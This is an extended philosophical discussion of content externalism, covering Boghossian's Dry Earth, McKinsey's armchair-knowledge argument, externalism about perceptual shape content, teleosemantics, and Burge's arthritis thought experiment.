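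Distant water may matter if somebody on the dry planet announces, "Let 'aqua' name whatever liquid is in fact most common in the universe." If that liquid is H2O, perhaps the speaker can now think about H2O without any contact with it, while a double in the barren universe who makes the same announcement cannot. Korman (2006), in *What Externalists Should Say About Dry Earth*, defends a similar device, a word that expresses one concept if there are aliens and another if there are not. Some externalists doubt that anyone can create a concept just by announcing a definition. They could say that the speaker has only the general thought that the most common liquid, whatever it is, is wet, and that the double has it too.

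### Hydrogen, oxygen and other speakers

Vera's theory depends on what her universe contains, including the hydrogen and oxygen she has handled. Recanati uses the same example to argue that a system of concepts can depend on the environment as a whole without each concept depending on its own object. A person with no water around could still have a concept of water through the neighboring concepts of hydrogen and oxygen.

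This moves the requirement for contact from water to its ingredients, and the requirement could move again. A physicist who had never encountered hydrogen might have worked out what it was from protons and electrons. Recanati argues that this can't go on forever. We could still partly understand "water" through "rain", "river" and "thirst" if the concept had no connection to the liquid itself. But if none of our concepts were connected to anything in the world, they would be a network of symbols that mean nothing.

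The remaining claim is that a thinker must have had contact with some things in order to think about others. This is still externalism, and it is fairly close to the strong kind because it requires interaction. But it isn't weak externalism about water, which requires water itself to exist. One could technically preserve the weak thesis by requiring only that water, its ingredients, or their ingredients exist, but the thesis would then no longer connect a thought with the existence of what the thought is about.

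Moving the requirement to a community suits McGinn's version even less. The item X had to be non-mental, but other speakers help Oscar only because of what they think and mean by their words. They must also have acquired the concept somehow, and Boghossian (1997) remarks in *What the Externalist Can Know a Priori* that not everyone can have acquired it from somebody else. A community with neither water nor theory, like the one in the barren universe, has no concept to pass on.

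### What people on Dry Earth believe

If Oscar's doubles don't believe that water is wet, what do they believe? Boghossian raises this question with a planet he calls Dry Earth. Its people seem to see a clear, tasteless liquid in their rivers and taps, and they confidently call it "water", but the rivers and taps are empty. He doesn't describe the rest of the universe, so Dry Earth could be either the dry planet or part of the barren universe. The difference doesn't matter for his argument, because his opponents hold that beliefs about water require contact with it.

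Boghossian warns that an externalist can't conclude that these people lack a concept just because their word refers to nothing. Twin Earth shows that if a word had referred to something else, it would have expressed a different concept. It doesn't follow that a word with no referent expresses no concept. Similarly, a child's surname may depend on who the father is, but a child with no known father can still have a surname.

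Boghossian looks for a concept that "water" could express on Dry Earth. One candidate, which he finds natural, is a compound concept such as *the clear, colorless, tasteless liquid that flows in the taps and rivers around here*. The people there would simply be wrong to believe that such a liquid exists. But the Twin Earth argument assumes that Oscar's concept of water is atomic, rather than a description that H2O and XYZ would both fit. People on Dry Earth use the word just as Oscar does, as far as their inner states go. Boghossian thinks that whether a concept has parts depends on its internal structure and can't vary with what is in the lakes.

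The other candidate is an atomic concept. Boghossian asks what it would take for a liquid to fall under such a concept. The word's history doesn't connect it to any substance, so nothing determines whether the concept would apply to H2O, XYZ or one of countless other possibilities. An externalist about concepts holds that a concept determines what it applies to, so if there is no fact about what this one would apply to, there is no fact about which concept it is. Boghossian infers that the externalist must say the word expresses no determinate concept. People on Dry Earth would then express no belief when they say "Water is wet", though it would seem to them that they did.

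Korman reports a different dilemma from Gabriel Segal's *A Slim Book about Narrow Content* (2000). Either the Dry Earth concept would apply to anything with the right surface properties, or it could not apply to anything under any circumstances. Segal thinks the first option is intuitively right, but that it would be ad hoc for externalists to accept it after rejecting the same view of our own word "water". He finds the second plainly counterintuitive, since there are no ghosts but the concept of a ghost could have applied to something.

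Korman answers that externalists usually argue for a thesis about natural kinds, whose actual samples share a physical makeup. A concept with no actual samples falls outside this thesis, so externalists can judge such concepts case by case. For example, they can follow Kripke, as many do, in thinking that there could not have been unicorns, without having to say the same about hoverboards.

Korman also explains how the same word could work differently on different planets. Speakers have tacit intentions about their words, which Korman spells out as a set of conditionals. If the samples they call "water" all have one makeup, the word applies to whatever has that makeup. If every river and ocean has its own chemistry, the word applies to anything that looks and behaves like water. Another conditional covers the case in which no such liquid exists. To fill it in, Korman imagines that we have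 been hallucinating, that the hallucination ends, and that years later a liquid with all the expected features falls as rain. Korman thinks it would be right to call this liquid water. If so, then in the empty case the word applies to whatever has the features that people believed water to have. Korman leaves room for other judgments about the rain, because either answer is consistent with externalism.

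People on Dry Earth have matching intentions, so their word also expresses a concept, which Korman calls *dwater*. They believe that dwater is wet, which is a different belief from Oscar's. The concept may apply to exactly the same possible liquids as a long description does without being built from that description, so it can be atomic and still have definite conditions of application.

Korman also challenges Boghossian's claim that internal structure alone determines whether a concept has parts. Suppose Oscar picks up "H2O" by ear as an unbroken name, "aichtuwo", and uses it with whatever meaning it has for others. In our community, the concept he expresses is compound. Oscar's double is internally alike but lives among people whose experts treat the name as a single unit, so his concept is atomic. Larkin (2002), in *Comments on Pryor's "Externalism about Content and McKinsey-Style Reasoning"*,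 replies more briefly that no single concept has to be atomic in one place and compound in another, because the word expresses two different concepts. This doesn't fully answer Boghossian, who had asked how the same inner use of a word could go with either kind of concept, but Korman's example shows one way this could happen.

Boghossian's dilemma therefore doesn't force an externalist to say that people on Dry Earth have no beliefs about the supposed liquid. Their belief explains why they hold glasses under empty taps, which is a good reason to say they have it. If Korman's judgment about the rain is right, the doubles on the dry planet and in the barren universe also share the belief that there is dwater somewhere, and distant water affects whether that belief is true but not its content. The belief is true on the dry planet, because distant H2O has the right surface features, and false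 in the barren universe.

### Phlogiston

Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning wood gives off a substance called phlogiston, which does not exist. Caloric, a supposed fluid of heat, does not exist either. Boghossian says that Dry Earth differs from these cases mainly in how pervasive the error is.

If "phlogiston" expressed no concept, these chemists had no beliefs about phlogiston. That is very hard to accept, because they designed experiments around it and argued about its properties. Their opponents also said something true when they denied that phlogiston existed, and a sentence has to mean something to be true.

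An externalist can reply that "phlogiston" always expressed a compound concept, roughly *the substance that burning things give off*, while nobody needed a theory to introduce "water". This is a sensible account of the historical case. Neither the strong nor the weak thesis holds for that concept, since people had it in a world without phlogiston.

A chemist of 1770 would not have put "water" and "phlogiston" in different classes. He meant both words to name real substances, and he was right only about "water". He could not have discovered this by examining his own intentions. If "water" had also failed to name a real substance, he would still have had thoughts that he expressed with it, and they would have seemed no different to him. This matters for the objection that externalism makes knowledge of the world too easy.

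### McKinsey's argument from the armchair

Philosophers call knowledge *a priori* if a person can have it by reflection alone. McKinsey argued in 1991 that externalists can't allow people a priori knowledge of their own thoughts. *Forms of Externalism and Privileged Access* (McKinsey 2002) restates the argument. Let E be a statement that things of a certain kind exist outside Oscar, where there could have been no such things.

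1. Oscar can know a priori that he is thinking that water is wet.
2. That Oscar is thinking that water is wet logically implies E.
3. If a person can know one thing a priori, and it logically implies another, then the person can know the other thing a priori too.
4. So Oscar can know E a priori.

McKinsey holds that the conclusion is absurd whatever E is, and that an externalist who accepts line 2 must therefore give up line 1. In Boghossian's simpler version, Oscar reasons that if he has the concept of water, then water exists; that he has the concept; and therefore that water exists. For Oscar to know this conclusion a priori, he must also know the "if" statement a priori. Dry Earth was meant to show that an externalist can know it, by ruling out the possibility that "water" expresses a concept when there is no water. If Korman is right about Dry Earth, this part of Boghossian's argument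 fails.

McKinsey left E open on purpose, because externalists disagree about what thoughts require. The more modest the requirement, the more modest the conclusion:

| If thinking that water is wet requires... | then Oscar could deduce that... |
|---|---|
| interaction with water (the strong thesis) | he has interacted with water |
| water somewhere in his world (the weak thesis) | water exists somewhere |
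| water, or other speakers who have the concept | water exists, or other people with the concept do |
| something or other outside him | he is not the only thing there is |

The weak thesis leaves Oscar with a safer conclusion. "Water exists somewhere" follows from "I have interacted with water" but not the other way round, and in a large universe it is more likely to be true. But people who wanted to know whether there is water beyond Earth have had to look for it, and Oscar would reach his conclusion without looking. The weak conclusion is also stranger in one respect, because contact with water at least leaves traces in a person, whereas Oscar would now be drawing conclusions about galaxies from which no signal may ever reach him. A chemist in 1770 could have used the same reasoning to conclude that phlogiston must exist somewhere.

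McKinsey concedes that some may find the last conclusion in the table less absurd than the others, but he rejects it too. Boghossian considers the conclusion about other speakers, which fits Burge's view of a chemically ignorant thinker, and finds it as unpalatable as the claim that water exists. Neither names McGinn's weak thesis, but their reasoning clearly applies to it.

### Replies to the argument

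Anthony Brueckner replied to McKinsey in 1992 that the externalism under attack wasn't Burge's. Macdonald notes his point that *Other Bodies* argues against the view that thinking about water requires water. He is right, but McKinsey can replace E with Burge's own either-or condition. Jessica Brown did much the same. According to Noordhof's *Outsmarting the McKinsey-Brown Argument*, Brown held that, for certain concepts, externalists must accept that we can know a priori that either there are instances of the kind or there is a linguistic community that has the concept. Her argument requires that people can tell a priori that they are "agnostic" about the concept, roughly that their own understanding doesn't settle what it applies to. Brueckner denied that externalists have to grant this, and argued that people learn only from experience whether they belong to a linguistic community.

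Brueckner also questioned the word "logically" in line 2. An externalist might hold that there is no possible situation in which E is false and Oscar thinks that water is wet, without holding that logic or the meanings of words guarantee this. Philosophers call this looser connection metaphysical implication, and line 3 is not plausible when applied to it. If water could not have been anything but H2O, then there is no possible situation in which two and two make four and water lacks hydrogen. So if a priori knowledge always followed metaphysical implications, anyone who knew a priori that two and two make four could also know a priori that water contains hydrogen.

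McKinsey accepts that the argument needs logical implication, but objects that the metaphysical version of externalism is too easy to satisfy. If, as Kripke held, no human being could have existed without their actual parents, then every human thought, even the thought that God exists, metaphysically requires something outside the thinker. Weak externalism about perception faces a similar charge of triviality. The objection works against an externalist who says only that thoughts require something external. It is weaker against the claim that thinking about water requires water in particular, since having parents doesn't explain that requirement. Brueckner's distinction seems to be the best defense for both strong and weak externalists.

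James Pryor offered a reply at a conference in 2002 and developed it in a 2007 paper. Larkin, who commented on the earlier version, sets it out as a choice between two readings of Dry Earth. On the "fallback" reading, if the people who first used "water" failed to pick out a real kind, the word expresses some concept of surface qualities instead. Oscar then can't know the "if" statement without first knowing that he isn't on Dry Earth. On the "external or bust" reading, the word would then express nothing, so Oscar can't know a priori that he is having a thought with any content. On both readings, he has to learn something about the world before he can use the argument to learn about it.

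Larkin accepts the first half of this but not the second. A small child can know that she is thinking that water puts out fires before she has any notion of a thought's content, so she can hardly need to establish first that her thought has one. That seems right about the child, but it leaves open what to say about her double on Dry Earth, who on the "bust" reading would be just as confident while thinking nothing. Larkin prefers to reject the "if" statement on either reading. Oscar can know that *water* is a concept that depends on the environment only if he knows that some other possible environment differs from his own in the relevant way, and this requires knowing what his own is like. *Twin Earth, Dry Earth, and Knowing the Width of Water* makes the related point that nobody can know a priori that a liquid could share all of water's surface features without being water. The chemist who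 used both "water" and "phlogiston" is a good example of this.

McKinsey's own version of the argument depends only on line 3 and the claim that the implication is a logical one. It doesn't require that people can know externalist claims a priori, and McKinsey agrees that they usually can't, so none of this directly affects it.

Another reply concedes the premises and denies that Oscar can learn anything from them. *Some Reflections on the Acquisition of Warrant by Inference* (Wright 2003) calls an argument cogent if it could move someone to rational conviction of its conclusion. A valid argument with well-supported premises fails this test if a person needs support for the conclusion before having any for the premises. Martin Davies proposed a similar reply to McKinsey. Stephen Schiffer suggested to Boghossian an example of an argument that nobody could use to discover that teeth exist: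 I have a toothache; if I have a toothache, then teeth exist; so teeth exist.

Boghossian answers that a person can tell a priori only that there is a toothache sort of pain, not that the pain is in a tooth, since a toothless person might feel the same. This is sensible, but Oscar's case may be similar, in which case he can tell a priori only that he is having a water sort of thought. Boghossian could accept that result, since he wants to show only that externalism and a priori self-knowledge conflict. An externalist who wants to keep both has to explain how thinking about water differs from having a toothache.

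*Transmission of Warrant and Closure of Apriority* (McKinsey 2003) discusses the replies by Davies and Wright, which McKinsey had already tried to answer in 2002. Suppose Oscar needs support for "water exists" before he can know what he is thinking. If that support is empirical, his knowledge of his own thought depends on observation, and line 1 is false. If it isn't, he knows a priori that water exists. The only way to avoid both conclusions is to say that Oscar may take the existence of water for granted without either kind of support, and it is not obvious why he should be allowed to.

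McKinsey's own solution is to reject line 1 for some thoughts. Dave, a new graduate student, sees a man in old clothes sweeping the seminar room and takes him for a janitor. The man is Larry, the department chairman. A colleague can truly say, "Dave thinks that Larry is a janitor", which implies that Larry exists, so Dave can't know a priori that the report is true. McKinsey holds that Dave can know a priori whatever makes his thought the thought it is, and that this never implies that anything outside him exists. The example is convincing largely because "Larry" in the report only picks out a man and conveys nothing about how Dave thinks of him. "Water" in a report about Oscar seems to do more than pick out a liquid, and McKinsey admits that natural kind terms are the harder case.

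## Seeing shapes, shadows and cracks: does perceptual content depend on the world?

Water has a hidden makeup, so two liquids can look and behave alike and still differ in kind. Being square doesn't depend on anything hidden. A tile with four equal straight sides and four right angles is square, whatever else we later discover about it. So nobody can tell a Twin Earth story about squares by swapping in a lookalike, as Putnam swapped XYZ for H2O.

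McGinn gave shape as one example of a content for which only weak externalism holds. In *Mental Content* he accepted Twin Earth cases for natural kinds such as water but denied that there are any for observational contents, such as something's looking square. He also argued that a critic cannot construct such a case by changing what causes the experience.

### A different cause for the same experience

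Suppose that Ruth's visual system enters state B when she looks at a square tile. She reaches out, runs her finger in a straight line along one edge and turns a right angle at the corner. A duplicate of Ruth lives where light bends so oddly that round tiles put people in state B. When the duplicate looks at a round tile, she makes the same movements, and her finger slides off it. If B's usual external cause alone determined what B represents, B would represent roundness in the duplicate's world, and she would be seeing the tile correctly. McGinn judged that in cases of this kind the tile looks square to the duplicate, because her movements suit a square tile. She is therefore under an illusion. On this view, changing the external cause of B while her behavior stays the same does not change how the tile looks to her.

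The two women would not remain duplicates for long, because once they reached out to touch, Ruth would feel an edge and her double would feel air. The comparison works only before they touch anything, or for a creature that can't check by touch.

Ludwig reaches a similar verdict about a frog. Throughout its short life, air-gun pellets rather than flies trigger the state that makes it shoot out its tongue. A theory that considers only causes implies that the frog sees the pellets as pellets. But its behavior would then make no sense, so it is more natural to say that the frog takes them for flies, or for food. Ludwig points out that behavior supports this interpretation only if we also have an independent idea of the creature's goals. If frogs lived on metal, shooting out a tongue at a pellet would not be a mistake.

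McGinn took the goals from biology. On his view, B represents squareness because its biological job is to help people deal with square things. Squareness is therefore part of the account of what B represents, even if Ruth has never encountered a square. In his review in the London Review of Books, Hacking said that the biological idea still needed a great deal of work.

McGinn's argument is about how things *look*, which can mean either what an experience is like or what it represents. Prosser explains in *Affordances and Phenomenal Character in Spatial Perception* that philosophers disagree about whether a person's inner state determines what an experience is like. If it does, seeing the tile must feel the same to both women whatever they do with their hands, and the appeal to behavior adds nothing. The argument is more useful as a claim about which shape the experience represents the tile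 as having.

### Shadows, cracks and crackdows

In "Cartesian Error and the Objectivity of Perception" (1986), Burge described a case in which behavior does not favor one content over another. Farkas (2003), in "Does Twin Earth Rest on a Mistake?", calls the perceiver Sebastian. He often sees small shadows on a softly colored surface, and occasionally mistakes a crack of the same size for a shadow. He never tells the two apart and has no tendency to try, by touch or otherwise. According to Burge, Sebastian's experiences represent shadows, so he is in error whenever a crack causes such an experience.

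In a second world, peculiar optical laws prevent visible shadows, but there are plenty of cracks. Whenever Sebastian sees a shadow in the first world, he sees a crack in the second. His eyes receive the same stimulation in both worlds, and he is exactly the same inside. Burge holds that Sebastian's experiences in the second world correctly represent cracks.

Burge drew this conclusion from general premises about perception, not from intuition alone. His premises are that perceptual experience is about things that exist independently of the mind, that it represents them as being of particular kinds and not merely as "whatever causes this experience", and that some perceptual states have their content partly because perceivers have interacted with the things they represent. Farkas notes that an internalist can accept a harmless version of the last premise. Perhaps nobody had the concept *platypus*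 before encountering the animal in Australia, but this does not show that nobody could have had it without encountering one.

Gabriel Segal replied to a related use of the example in 1989. Farkas builds a view from this reply on which Sebastian's experiences have the same content in both worlds. They represent "crackdows", Segal's word for a broader kind that includes shadows and cracks. On this view, Sebastian is right every time, even about the cracks in the first world. Farkas adds that *crackdow* need not mean *shadow or crack*, just as *horse* does not mean *stallion, mare or gelding*.

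To support this, Farkas asks us to compare two possible versions of our history. In one, nearly all the cracks we meet are less than half a centimeter deep. In the other, they are all between half a centimeter and a centimeter. We don't care about the difference, so it is hard to believe that each history would give us a different concept, one that excluded the other history's cracks. Cracks also differ in age and temperature. If every feature the samples happened to share restricted what a concept applied to, people would have absurdly narrow concepts without knowing it. A decorator who repaints only walls with deep cracks does distinguish them from shallow ones, but the decorator's interests don't affect anybody else's concept. The difference between shadows and cracks does matter to us, and Burge describes Sebastian's surroundings in our terms.

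This is convincing about Sebastian, but widening the content can go too far. A pencil line of the right width might also look the same to him. If his experience represents everything he can't distinguish from a shadow, he can never mistake a lookalike for the real thing. Some account of error has to limit the content, and McGinn used behavior and biological function for this purpose.

Segal's reply also supports internalism less than it may appear to. It removes an example of duplicates whose contents differ, but it leaves open whether anybody could represent crackdows in a world without them. A weak externalist can accept the reply and still say that crackdows must exist somewhere for anyone to represent them. McGinn claimed that perceptual content depends on the world in this way, without a Twin Earth case.

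Burge's use of different optical laws creates a further difficulty. Farkas observes that a person's physical makeup depends on the laws of nature, so if the laws differ enough, there may be no duplicate to compare. Ludwig makes the same objection to thought experiments by Martin Davies, because we identify basic physical properties partly by the laws they obey. Burge's case is less open to this objection if some local accident of lighting hides the shadows instead.

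### What the science of vision requires

In another 1986 paper, Burge argued that David Marr's computational theory of vision already classifies perceptual states by their relations to the environment. He has maintained this view. The abstract of the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* describes his position as a framework that perceptual psychology had assumed without spelling out.

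Marr's theory relies on facts about the world. One component recovers the three-dimensional shape of a moving object from flat images. Many shapes fit the same images, so the system needs an assumption to choose among them. Shimon Ullman proved that three distinct views of four points not all in one plane determine their arrangement if the points belong to a rigid body. A visual system that treats moving objects as rigid will therefore usually get their shapes right in a world like ours, where moving objects are usually rigid.

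Egan (1992), in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, denies that this makes the mechanism depend on its surroundings. The same mechanism could exist in a world of rubbery objects, where it would usually fail. A computational theory identifies inner states by the formal operations the system performs on them, so physical duplicates are also computational duplicates. Egan illustrates this with an example from Davies. A component of one creature's visual system, the "visex", calculates the surface structure of objects from differences between the two eyes' images. A physically identical component of another creature's auditory system, the "audex", represents properties of sounds. Swapping them would not change how either creature worked, so Egan counts them as the same computational device.

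Egan nevertheless holds that the contents scientists assign to such states are usually wide. This is consistent because, on Egan's view, a computational state does not have its content essentially. The success of Marr's theory therefore can't settle the dispute between Burge and his critics, since the theory may classify mechanisms narrowly and still use wide contents to explain how they help an animal get around.

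### A creature on a track

McGinn's argument depends on changing the cause of a state while leaving the behavior unsuited to the new cause. Davies tried to avoid this mismatch by constructing Twin cases in which both the external cause and the behavior differ, and evolution has fitted the behavior to the cause in each world.

Ludwig shows that the recipe can work for a very simple creature. It lives on a one-dimensional track and feeds at places where flashes of light and bursts of sound occur together. Two sound detectors tell it which way to go. It registers the time *t* between the light and the sound, and spends energy in proportion to *t* on moving. In this imaginary world, sound travels faster in a denser medium, and a given amount of energy also carries the creature farther. If *ρ* is the density and *c*₁ to *c*₄ are constants, then:

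- the speed of sound is *v* = *c*₁*ρ*
- the distance to the food is *c*₂*tv*, which equals *c*₁*c*₂*tρ*
- the energy spent is *c*₃*t*
- the distance moved is *c*₄ × energy × *ρ*, which equals *c*₃*c*₄*tρ*

The creature reaches its food whenever *c*₁*c*₂ = *c*₃*c*₄, whatever the density of the medium. If the medium is twice as dense, the same inner state occurs when the food is twice as far away, and the same effort carries the creature twice as far. So two duplicates could be in the same state and both reach their food, even if one's food is three units away and the other's is six.

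Ludwig doubts that such a creature has any mental states, or that anyone could describe a convincing case as complex as our own. Even if the example works for distance, it doesn't work for shape, because doubling every length only turns a small square into a larger one. To turn squares into oblongs, the medium would have to stretch distances in one direction only. A creature that could lay its own body along each side would notice the difference, and its inner states would then no longer match its twin's. This supports McGinn's view that shape is especially resistant to Twin Earth cases, though it doesn't prove that none is possible.

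### Three levels of content

Recanati retells Burge's 1986 case with fruit. Someone sees a pear and takes it for an apple, because the pear activates the perceptual state that apples usually activate. In another world there are no apples, and pears normally activate that state. The same person sees the same pear there and is in the same inner state, but now correctly sees it as a pear. (Burge's paper uses letters for the objects, according to Farkas, so the fruit may be Recanati's own addition.)

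The example separates two ways in which a state can depend on its surroundings. The particular pear causes this occurrence of the state, and replacing it with another piece of fruit changes what the thought is about. The normal environment, meaning the circumstances that usually cause states of this type, determines what the fruit is seen *as*. A third way appears when Oscar and Twin Oscar each look at a fountain on their own planet and think, "This water has a strange color."

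| Level of content | What it depends on | The thought about the fountain |
|---|---|---|
| Wide content | what causes the state on this occasion | differs, because the men are looking at different liquids |
| First-order narrow content | what normally causes states of this type | differs, because one thinks of the liquid as water and the other as twater |
| Second-order narrow content | neither of these, but still on the environment through related concepts | is the same for both |

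"Narrow" is a relative term here. The twins share only the content in the last row, and Recanati holds that even this content depends on the world, because neighboring concepts still tie it to the environment.

This classification also casts doubt on an earlier argument by McGinn. In 1982 he distinguished what a state represents from what it represents that thing *as*, since otherwise misrepresentation would be impossible. He took the second to be internal to the individual. Recanati accepts the distinction but uses the example of the apple and the pear to argue that what something is seen as also depends on the world.

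Dependence on the normal environment is more demanding than McGinn's weak thesis. If apples normally cause a state, then apples exist or have existed, but apples could exist in a distant galaxy without normally causing any state in anybody here. It also differs from the strong thesis, which requires the individual thinker to have interacted with the item. A chick might hatch with a state that hawks normally cause and spend its life in a shed without seeing one. The chick can meet Recanati's condition through its species, but it doesn't meet the requirement of the strong thesis as McGinn defined it.

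But Ruth's double is a problem for this view. Round tiles normally cause state B in her world, so on a simple reading of "normal", B represents roundness there. McGinn directed his argument from behavior against that result.

### What makes a cause normal

Teleosemantic theories offer another account of "normal". They hold that a state's content depends on the function the state acquired through selection or learning. Macdonald explains function with a chameleon that turns green. Its change of color counts as camouflage because similar changes hid enough of its ancestors for the trait to spread. In a pink room the change no longer hides the animal, but it still has the same function. Millikan writes "Normal" with a capital N to separate this historical sense from what is usual or average. For example, the function of sperm is to fertilize eggs, even though very few sperm ever reach one.

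This handles the case of the tiles better than the statistical reading does. If B had always led people to make square movements around round things, selection would not have favored it. A state can acquire the function of guiding action only if its causes and the resulting behavior have matched often enough.

It is less clear how to describe a function precisely. A frog's tongue might have the function of catching small dark moving things, or of catching frog food. The choice matters because a frog that strikes at a black spot makes a mistake only on the second description. Macdonald thinks the frog's limited eyesight favors the first. But Macdonald argues that even if the function is to catch food, it is to catch the kind of food frogs evolved to eat. A frog that lands among unfamiliar but nourishing insects is lucky to benefit from eating them.

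Ludwig objects that evolution can't supply content in this way. Natural selection requires only that creatures survive and reproduce better than their rivals. It doesn't follow that they have experiences, that selection favored those experiences for giving information, or that the experiences are mostly accurate. If we stipulate that two duplicates in different surroundings both see accurately, their contents will differ, but only because of the stipulation. Ludwig also points out that people understood what a perceptual experience was long before they had heard of evolution.

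The point about understanding has limited force because, as Macdonald notes, theorists such as Millikan do not present their accounts as conceptual truths. They can compare themselves to chemists, who discovered what water is without analyzing the word. The point about accuracy is more serious. Teleosemanticists have to show that representing something correctly is part of how a state helped its owners. Another difficulty is that, as *In Defense of Narrow Mindedness* observes, a physically identical mechanism with no history of selection would lack whatever depends on that history. This is the basis of the well-known Swampman objection.

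Teleosemantics does not quite match McGinn's weak thesis either. In its simplest form, it requires that ancestors encountered the thing represented, not just that the thing exists somewhere. More flexible forms relax this requirement. A honeybee's dance can direct other bees to a place that no bee has danced about before, because selection shaped the whole system of dances rather than each dance separately. Vision might likewise have evolved to handle shapes in general, so that B could represent squares even if none of Ruth's ancestors saw one. But then it is unclear why any squares have to exist.

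### Macdonald's argument from washing

Macdonald offers a different argument for externalism, based on what is needed to explain successful action. Macdonald uses Twin Earth only as a later test. The argument concerns thoughts about natural kinds, but Macdonald expects it to apply more widely.

To explain why Sue washes with water and not with sand, we have to mention her attitude to water. But if we only want to explain why she washes at all, it seems enough to say that she wants to be clean and believes that washing will make her clean, without mentioning any substance. If narrow content is ever enough to explain an action, it should be enough here.

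Macdonald argues that explanations of Sue's washing that leave out the substance she uses depend on other explanations that mention it, and that the contents in these other explanations are wide. Someone who rubs herself with tar may believe that she is washing, but she isn't. So whether Sue's movements count as washing depends on whether she uses an appropriate substance. When she succeeds, it is no accident that she has picked up something that cleans. To explain this, we have to mention intentions directed at the substance itself.

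An obvious objection is that twater also gets people clean, so appropriateness can't explain why Sue thinks about water and her twin about twater. Macdonald replies that what is appropriate depends on the agent as well as the place. If Sue arrives on Twin Earth and washes with twater, it works, but only by luck. Her action is intelligible in the same way as putting salt in her tea after mistaking it for sugar. But Macdonald assumes that Sue is thinking about water, which an internalist would dispute. An internalist could also say that Sue's true belief about a clear liquid that cleans explains her success on both planets.

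The argument is more persuasive for shape. If Sue fits a square lid on a square box, she succeeds because both are square, and no other shape could explain her success in the same way. It is therefore natural to mention squareness when explaining what she does. However, Macdonald allows that successful action is contingent and that creatures might regularly fail at what they attempt. So the argument shows which contents we need to explain success when it occurs, but it doesn't show that having those contents requires success. Macdonald later says that Sue can't get washing wrong *all* the time. If that is a condition on her having the relevant thoughts, then having them requires suitable things in her own environment, which is more than weak externalism claims.

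Macdonald does not treat psychology as a branch of biology, despite the comparison with functions. When we ascribe a belief, we have to respect how things seem to the believer, and no such constraint applies to chameleons. Macdonald therefore rejects Millikan's further conclusion that the norms of rationality lie outside the thinker in the way that functions do.

### Does requiring squareness require anything?

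On McGinn's weak thesis about shape, nobody can represent something as square unless squareness exists. Many philosophers think that properties exist whether or not anything has them. If so, squareness is an abstract object, like a number, and requiring it to exist rules out nothing. Ludwig notes that the debate over externalism was never about whether thinkers are related to abstract objects.

On McGinn's later definition, how a state seems to its subject does not wholly fix its content. This avoids the question of whether the external item could have been missing. The definition helps with water, since drinking H2O and drinking XYZ feel the same, but it helps less with squares. If a difference in shape always makes a difference to how things seem, it is hard to see what squareness itself would determine that how things seem does not already fix.

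One could instead require that something actually *be* square. This condition is not trivial, since the world could have contained only pebbles and clouds. It may even be too strict, because perhaps no physical object has exactly equal sides, yet people can still see tiles as square. A defender of the condition would then have to let roughly square things satisfy it.

McKinsey charges that a merely metaphysical externalism is too easy to satisfy. The charge rests partly on the claim that human beings must have had parents, but it may also be true that no being complex enough to think, human or not, could exist alone. In that case, even the belief that two and two make four would be wide on a metaphysical definition, which no internalist ever meant to deny. McKinsey concludes that an interesting externalism must claim that the thought *logically* or *conceptually* implies that something external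 exists.

That remedy has a price, because it exposes externalism to McKinsey's own argument about armchair knowledge. A weak externalist can instead make the condition specific to the content, as the claim that thinking about water requires water does. Lumen Learning quotes McGinn as saying that, for externalists, the environment is "constitutive of the very nature of mental states", and a general fact about what thinkers need in order to exist doesn't meet that description. A weak thesis with real content would have to say something like this:

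> A person can represent things as square only if square things exist, or have existed, outside that person. An intrinsic duplicate of that person in a world without square things would represent something else, or nothing, *because* the square things were missing.

McGinn's own argument against the strong thesis about shape also counts against a weak thesis that requires square things. Suppose that a duplicate of Ruth lives in the world of pebbles and clouds, and that a trick of the light puts her in state B. She moves her finger in a straight line and then turns a right angle. If movements suited to a square show that something looks square to Ruth's double among the round tiles, they should show the same for this duplicate.

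McGinn could reply that B has no function connected with squares in a world that never had any. But if vision evolved to deal with shapes in general, B could have that function anyway. The condition would then be that things with some shape exist, and Ruth's own brain would satisfy it. To prevent this, one would have to require that her ancestors dealt successfully with shaped things around them. This is a substantial form of externalism, and it allows Ruth to see squares without having encountered one, but it requires a history of contact with shaped things rather than just their existence.

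## The patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh

The duplicates in the earlier cases differed in what they had drunk, seen or evolved among. In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) described two situations in which a man has the same body, life and diseases, differing only in how the people around him use a word. He argued that this difference is enough to change what the man believes.

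### The case in three steps

In *Belief ascriptions and social externalism*, Loeffler (2013) calls the patient Bert. Bert is intelligent and speaks English well. He has had arthritis for years, and most of what he believes about it is true. He thinks it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, that stiff joints are a symptom, and that liver cancer would be worse. He also thinks he has developed arthritis in his thigh, and he tells his doctor so. The doctor answers that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, which Bert could have learned from any dictionary. Bert is surprised, but he gives up his view and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

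Burge then imagines that Bert had lived the same life in a community that uses "arthritis" more broadly. Doctors, dictionary writers and informed laypeople there apply the word to arthritis and to various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in Bert's thigh. Until he speaks to the doctor, everything that happens in his body is the same as in the first situation. He feels the same pains and says the same words to himself. Loeffler calls him Twert in this second situation.

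The last step is to conclude that Twert doesn't believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, even though he says, "I have arthritis in my thigh." The word "arthritis" in his community does not mean arthritis, no other word he knows means it either, and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. Philosophers call the broader category that his community's word covers "tharthritis". Twert believes that he has tharthritis in his thigh, and he is right, whereas Bert's belief is false. The difference also affects beliefs that have nothing to do with thighs, since Bert may believe that his father had arthritis and Twert can't.

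Burge remarks that the patient could have died as soon as he voiced his fear. So the doctor's reply doesn't create the difference between the two beliefs, though it helps to show it.

### How much a person can get wrong

On Burge's view, a person can believe something about arthritis without fully understanding what arthritis is, as long as the misunderstanding isn't too great. Burge gives the example of a man who thinks "orangutan" is the name of a fruit drink and asks for more at breakfast. We wouldn't report this man as believing that he has been drinking orangutans. Bert's misunderstanding is much less serious, because he applies "arthritis" correctly most of the time.

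According to Abath's *Incomplete Understanding of Concepts and Knowing in Part What Something Is*, having the concept of arthritis is knowing what arthritis is, and a person can know this in part. Sawyer (2003), in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, distinguishes two kinds of conceptual error. Someone who calls overstuffed armchairs "sofas" has only a partial grasp of the concept, because she can't always tell which things are sofas. Someone else might identify sofas perfectly and still have a false theory of what they are. Bert's error about arthritis is of the first kind.

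His readiness to be corrected matters too. Suppose he had told the doctor, "I use 'arthritis' for anything like the trouble in my joints, wherever it is." The doctor could have said that this was an unusual way to talk, but not that Bert was wrong about his thigh. By giving up his view, Bert shows that he had meant by "arthritis" whatever other people mean by it. This is deference, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes it in Burge's explanation of why the patient's belief is about arthritis at all. (A dog has no words for anyone to correct, so the argument doesn't extend to animals.)

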